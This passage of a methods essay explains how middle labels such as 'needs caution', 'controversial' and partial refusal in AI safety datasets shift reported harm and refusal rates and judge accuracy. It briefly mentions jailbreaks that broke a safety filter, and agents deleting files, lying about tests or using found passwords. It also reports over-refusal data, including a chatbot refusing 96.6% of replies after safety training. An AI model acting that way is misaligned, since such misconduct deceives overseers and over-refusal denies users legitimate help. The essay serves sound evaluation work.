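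Better prompts do not replace this check. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results for all of them. The same plan should state how uncodable items will be treated, because a researcher who sees both the 15-point gap and the zero may be tempted to report the more interesting one.

### Bounds, a correction or both

The choice depends on what people find when they read the random sample.

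| What the sample contains | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model errors, but a definite label for every item, including residual codes | A corrected estimate for each code |
| Ties or unknown answers, and very few model errors | Bounds |
| Both | Bounds with a correction at each end |
| Disagreement about what the category means | No estimate until the researcher has revised the codebook |

To report both, the researcher runs the correction twice, once with every ambiguous item in the sample labeled "no" and once with them all labeled "yes". In the example with 40 ties, this gives estimates of 20 and 30 percent. Including the margins of error, the range is about 17 to 34 percent. Comparing groups requires a separate sample from each, because the model's error rate and the share of uncodable items can differ between them.

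In a study of how often newspapers describe violence, a report that doesn't mention whether violence occurred is a clear "no", so a corrected percentage is enough and the study doesn't need bounds for such reports.

If the bounds are too wide, looking up a few of the missing answers can narrow them considerably. Suppose the researcher randomly samples 50 of the agency's 400 uncodable reports, finds other coverage of the same protests, and learns that 5 were violent. The rate among all 400 is then probably between 4 and 21 percent, which narrows the agency's range from 30 to 70 percent to about 32 to 39 percent. Looking up answers won't help with ties, but a written ruling will if the researcher applies it to both groups and also reports the result under the opposite ruling.

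## Uncertain and borderline items in safety labeling

AI developers label several kinds of text to check whether a system is safe. They label users' prompts and chatbots' replies as harmful or harmless, to train filters and to measure how often a chatbot writes something harmful. They label replies as refusals or answers, because a chatbot that turns down harmless requests is of little use. They also label transcripts of AI agents for misconduct, such as deleting files without permission or lying about a test result.

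Some items fit neither "safe" nor "unsafe". "How do I get rid of him?" could be about a lodger or a murder. A chatbot may refuse a request and then carry it out anyway. A transcript may show an agent deleting a folder but omit the earlier conversation in which the user may have told it to. Many safety datasets have a middle label for such items, but its meaning varies between datasets, and researchers usually merge it into "safe" or "unsafe" before they train a filter or calculate a rate.

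### Doubt and missing context

The oldest of these labels is "hard to say", from the Civil Comments dataset. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. According to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), annotators could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". "Hard to say" records that an annotator was unsure, but not why.

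In the Civil Comments dataset, answers that call a comment toxic count as 1, answers of "not toxic" or "hard to say" count as 0, and the comment's score is the average. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give 0.5 as the cutoff for calling a comment toxic. If four of ten annotators answer "toxic", three "not toxic" and three "hard to say", the score is 0.4 and the comment counts as not toxic. Without the three "hard to say" answers, the score would be 4/7, or 0.57, and the comment would count as toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) puts the toxic share at 7.99 percent of about two million comments. Leaving out the "hard to say" answers could raise that share but not lower it.

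*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected detailed safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 104 raters judged the same 350 conversations, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A separate, earlier question let raters report whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic.

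A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question, and "unsure" if they answered "unsure" at least once and never "yes". About 33 percent of the verdicts were "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". Raters had doubts more often than the 6 percent suggests, because someone who was unsure about five questions and answered "yes" to a sixth was recorded only as "unsafe". Under this rule, a low error rate on individual questions can also produce many wrong verdicts. If raters wrongly answered "yes" to 2 percent of the questions about harmless conversations, and these errors were independent, 28 percent of their verdicts on those conversations would be "unsafe".

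When Aroyo and colleagues took a majority vote of the raters, the result was more lenient than the experts' judgment. In 30 percent of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4 percent. The vote itself may be part of the reason, since 45 of 104 raters can call a conversation unsafe and the majority label will still be "safe".

NVIDIA's Aegis data has a middle label, "needs caution", which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AEGIS* so that a filter would not have to block every ambiguous request. Under the instructions, annotators use it both when they aren't sure whether a text is toxic and when they don't have enough context, so a reader can't tell from the label which reason applied. One example in the instructions, a line accusing somebody of wanting to hurt the speaker, could fit either reason.

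Aegis has a separate label, "other", for harms that aren't on its list. Annotators who chose it described the harm, and the researchers later turned the descriptions into nine new categories. "Other" always means harmful, so anyone reducing the labels to "safe" and "unsafe" can count it as "unsafe".

### Disagreement about policy

Two annotators can understand a text and still disagree because their employers have different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team, describes a family of filters that label prompts and replies "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or whose classification would differ between applications. Dark humor, for instance, may be acceptable in a gaming assistant but not in one for business users.

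The training data contained few controversial examples, so the Qwen Team assigned the "controversial" label automatically. They split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one classifier leaned toward "unsafe" and the other toward "safe". Each pair then labeled the half it had not seen. The team labeled a text "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed, and later used a larger model to clean up the labels.

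This procedure finds text close to a classifier's dividing line. Sensible policies will differ on some of this text, while the rest may be hard for the classifiers for other reasons, such as slang. The definition of "controversial" covers only the first kind, so a developer who wants to use the label to measure policy disagreement should have people read a sample first.

### Replies that refuse and answer

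*XSTest* (2023) is a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts. Its three labels for a chatbot's reply are full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In one partial refusal, the chatbot was asked about killing time at an airport. It declined to promote anything illegal, then listed ways to pass the time there.

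Unlike the other middle labels, partial refusal is a substantive category. It records that a reply partly refuses and partly answers. The annotators agreed on 94 to 98 percent of the replies, depending on the chatbot, so they had little doubt about what they were reading. Pooling partial refusal with "unsure" would therefore be a mistake.

Researchers merge the partial category with the others in different ways. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) uses three labels but counts only full refusals in its refusal rate. For *AbstentionBench*, which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, Kirichenko and colleagues had people sort 300 replies into full, partial and no abstention, but their judge model could answer only "yes" or "no". Under the judge's instructions, many mixed replies count as "yes", including one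 that points out an ambiguity and then answers each version of the question. Mixed replies therefore tend to raise the abstention rate in *AbstentionBench* and lower the refusal rate in the Safety Patching paper.

### How a merge changes the result

People labeled 29,048 prompts and conversations for *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025): 15,012 "unsafe", 10,196 "safe" and 3,840 "needs caution". For this dataset and two others, the table shows how much the reported rate depends on the middle label.

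| Reported rate | Middle label counts as "no" | Middle label dropped | Middle label counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe verdicts, Aroyo and colleagues | 33% | 35% | 39% |
| Unsafe items, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| Safe prompts that Llama 2 refused, *XSTest* | 38% | 48% | 60% |
| Safe prompts that GPT-4 refused, *XSTest* | 6.4% | 6.5% | 8.4% |

The range can be much wider within a subgroup. On 25 prompts with figurative language, Llama 2 fully refused 3 and partially refused 17, so its refusal rate was 12 or 80 percent, depending on whether partial refusals count.

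Merging categories also affects how well a filter seems to work. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues trained a "defensive" filter with "needs caution" counted as unsafe and a "permissive" one with it counted as safe. On their own test set, the defensive filter had an F1 of 0.85 and the permissive one 0.76. But according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), the evaluation always treats ambiguous items as unsafe, which favors the defensive filter. The test set had 639 unsafe and 148 ambiguous items, so a permissive filter that did exactly what it was trained to do would find 639 of the 787 items counted as unsafe, for an F1 of 0.90.

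Both filters scored 0.941 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures performance across all possible cutoffs. They were about equally good at ranking texts from harmless to harmful and differed mainly in their cutoff for labeling a text harmful. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has more lenient labels, the permissive filter scored higher, with an F1 of 0.77 against 0.68 for the other filter.

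The 2025 version of Aegis reversed the merge and counted "needs caution" as safe in all its experiments. This choice also affects how the chatbot's replies are labeled, because annotators had labeled whole conversations. Three language models voted on whether a reply was harmful only if the conversation was unsafe, and replies in safe conversations were automatically labeled safe. Under these rules, a reply in a borderline conversation is labeled safe without being judged separately.

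Qwen3Guard lets the user choose whether the "controversial" label counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). These are F1 scores, in percent, for the largest version on English prompts.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Average over all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

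Strict mode is 15 points better on the first Aegis dataset but only 4 points better on the second. We would expect roughly this difference if ambiguous items count as unsafe in the first and safe in the second, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the model an average of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for its best competitor. The Qwen Team calculated this average using whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. The competitors had only one mode, and Qwen3Guard would have come slightly behind with either of its modes fixed. Having two modes is still useful to a developer who knows which policy applies and can choose the mode in advance. On English replies, Qwen3Guard leads in both modes, averaging 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, compared with 79.9 for the best competitor.

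The merge also matters in training. The Qwen Team used a filter to train a small chatbot, rewarding it only when the filter labeled both its reasoning and its reply "safe", so "controversial" outputs received no reward. When the chatbot answered without a separate reasoning stage, the share of replies that an independent judge model rated safe rose from 47.5 to 99.7 percent, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. Treating doubtful replies as failures may have contributed, but refusing is also the easiest way to avoid "unsafe", and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A second reward that also scored helpfulness and penalized refusals brought the refusal rate down to 5.3 percent, with 86.5 percent of replies judged safe.

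### Errors of judge models

*XSTest* tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human annotators and found that it rarely used the middle label, partial refusal. Human annotators found that Llama 2 partially refused 21.6 percent of the safe prompts, while GPT-4 put the figure at 5.6 percent. The results for the 200 unsafe prompts were more worrying.

| Chatbot | Full compliance according to people | Full compliance according to GPT-4 |
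|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with safety instructions | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 2 without them | 0% | 27% |
| Mistral with safety instructions | 3.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral without them | 64% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 12% |

The order of the chatbots stayed about the same, so the judge was good enough for a rough ranking but useless for estimating how often a chatbot obeys a dangerous request. The original GPT-4 and these error rates are outdated, but later studies of judge models show a subtler version of the same problem.

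In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested three judges against human consensus labels. They chose the 300 replies to include both appropriate and inappropriate abstentions, used half to improve the judge's instructions, and used the other half for the final check. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision, expressed as the number of abstentions each judge would report for every 100 real ones in such a sample.

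| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported per 100 real abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | 80 |

The judges are almost equally accurate, but two of them would undercount abstentions by a fifth. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest model, which was the cheapest and had the highest recall. That model's false positives and missed abstentions nearly cancel out in this sample, where the scores imply that about 40 percent of the replies were abstentions. But if a chatbot abstained in only 5 percent of its replies, the same error rates would produce a reported rate of about 12 percent.

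The judge's prompt also included a label for whether the chatbot should have abstained, with a warning that the label might be wrong. This could lead a judge to count a borderline reply as correct and make the chatbot look better than it is. I would leave such a label out of a safety judge's prompt.

A separate judge in the same study decided whether answers were correct. At first, the researchers dropped any verdict other than "correct" or "incorrect". For the math and science questions, they changed the instructions so that unclear cases counted as "incorrect". If 70 answers were correct, 20 incorrect and 10 unclear, the first rule would give an accuracy of 78 percent and the second would give 70 percent.

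Qwen3Guard's scores also show how a middle label can hide errors. One of its benchmarks consists of 100 clearly unsafe prompts, so the F1 scores imply how many prompts received each label. The largest version must have labeled about 95 "unsafe", 4 "controversial" and 1 "safe". The four "controversial" labels are mistakes, but strict mode counts them as correct because it treats "controversial" as unsafe.

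The filter seems to label prompts "controversial" out of its own uncertainty more often in languages other than English. On a multilingual benchmark of toxic prompts, switching from strict to loose mode lowers the F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 percent in English, and from 83.9 to 43.9 percent on average in a group of 30 less widely tested languages. Policy differences between countries probably don't explain such a large gap. It is more likely that the filter is less certain about those languages.

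Judges can also mislabel safe text as harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026) predicts that judges will disagree about prompts in *XSTest* mainly when a prompt is "safe but sensitive" and a judge reacts to a keyword or applies a category of harm too broadly. This is an expectation rather than a measured rate, but it suggests that a pilot could include pairs of texts with the same alarming words, where only one is harmful.

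Most of these scores are for whole benchmarks, in which clear items outnumber borderline ones. A judge that is right on 98 of 100 clear items and 10 of 20 borderline ones has an accuracy of 90 percent. A developer who needs to know how a judge handles borderline items should have people mark those items in the test sample, then report the judge's error rate on them separately.

### When the judge declines to label

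A judge model has its own safety training and may refuse to label harmful text. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the Mistral replies in *XSTest*, including instructions for sexual assault, murder and genocide. The researchers rightly counted all 11 as full compliance. Ordinary software might have dropped these replies as invalid output, and a program that searches the output for the word "unsafe" and otherwise records "safe" would have labeled them safe.

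Even a few missing labels can distort the reported rate of harm. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful, and the judge declines to label 20 of the harmful ones but labels the rest correctly. Only 2 percent of all replies are unlabeled, but they make up 40 percent of the harmful ones. The reported rate is 30 out of 980, or 3.1 percent, instead of 5 percent.

Deliberate attacks can also leave a text without a label. Ghosh and colleagues tested their filters with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some made the filter produce toxic text, but most made it repeat a word or two until it reached its output limit, write nonsense or return nothing. A missing label is therefore a reason for suspicion, particularly if the text came from somebody trying to get past the filter.

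A judge model's refusal to label an item isn't proof that the item is harmful. The judge may also decline a news report about a massacre or a reply that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. Like other process failures, a refusal needs its own code. The developer can then try a second model on the refused items and have a person read whatever remains. The results should list the number of refusals separately for prompts that were meant to be harmful and those that weren't.

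### Ten unclear transcripts

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent on 100 tasks, and a judge model labels 12 of the transcripts as misconduct, 78 as no misconduct, and 10 as "unclear". The failure rate is 12 percent if the developer counts the unclear transcripts as harmless, 13.3 percent (12 of 90) if it drops them, and 22 percent if it counts them as failures. An older agent had 16 failures and no unclear transcripts, so the new agent looks safer by the first two calculations and worse by the third.

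The developer then checks why the 10 were unclear. In 4 of them, the judge declined to give a label. In 3, the log doesn't show whether the user had given permission. In the last 3, the agent used a password it had found in a file, and the rules don't mention found passwords.

| Step | Misconduct | None | Unclear | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels | 12 | 78 | 10 | 12 to 22% |
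| A person reads the 4 refusals and finds misconduct in 3 | 15 | 79 | 6 | 15 to 21% |
| The developer rules that a found password is misconduct only if the task didn't need it, which applies to 1 of 3 | 16 | 81 | 3 | 16 to 19% |

The new agent no longer looks safer than the old one. With only 100 transcripts per agent, a difference of a few points could be due to chance anyway. But the apparent improvement came from how the unclear transcripts were treated, and a developer who had recorded only "misconduct" or "no misconduct" would have had no reason to look at those 10 again. If the developer applies the new rule about passwords, the old agent's transcripts have to be judged by it too.

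### Two labels or three

The best argument for two labels is that somebody has to act on them, and a third label requires another rule that can go wrong. NVIDIA's video generation system, described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), checks each prompt with the defensive version of the Aegis filter, then either generates the video or shows an error message. It blocks prompts in listed categories such as violence and profanity and treats all others as safe. "Needs caution" is not a listed category, so the system as described lets a doubtful prompt through unless the filter also assigns it a listed category, even though the developers chose the defensive version.

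A middle label can also hide bad replies. A developer who publishes only the "unsafe" rate can lower that rate by moving bad replies to "controversial", without changing the chatbot. The label also lets a team put off the hard work of writing a rule that settles most borderline cases.

One reason to keep a separate label for uncertain items is that labels are easy to merge later, but a merge is often impossible to undo. Because Aegis kept "needs caution" separate, NVIDIA could train a defensive and a permissive filter from the same annotations. Someone who has only the published Civil Comments scores can't tell a comment that every annotator found harmless from one that every annotator found hard to judge, since both score 0.

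I find the case for a middle label stronger when a developer will analyze or reuse the labels. The objections are mostly to leaving items with that label unresolved, and a filter can still allow or block them if someone has written down how to handle them.

Annotators who choose the middle label should give a reason, with options that include at least "not enough context", "depends on policy" and "can't decide". A few clearly harmful test items will show whether the judge is using the middle label to avoid calling things unsafe. Two labels, safe and unsafe, are enough when nobody will review the items later, as in a filter that must decide in a fraction of a second and keeps no record.
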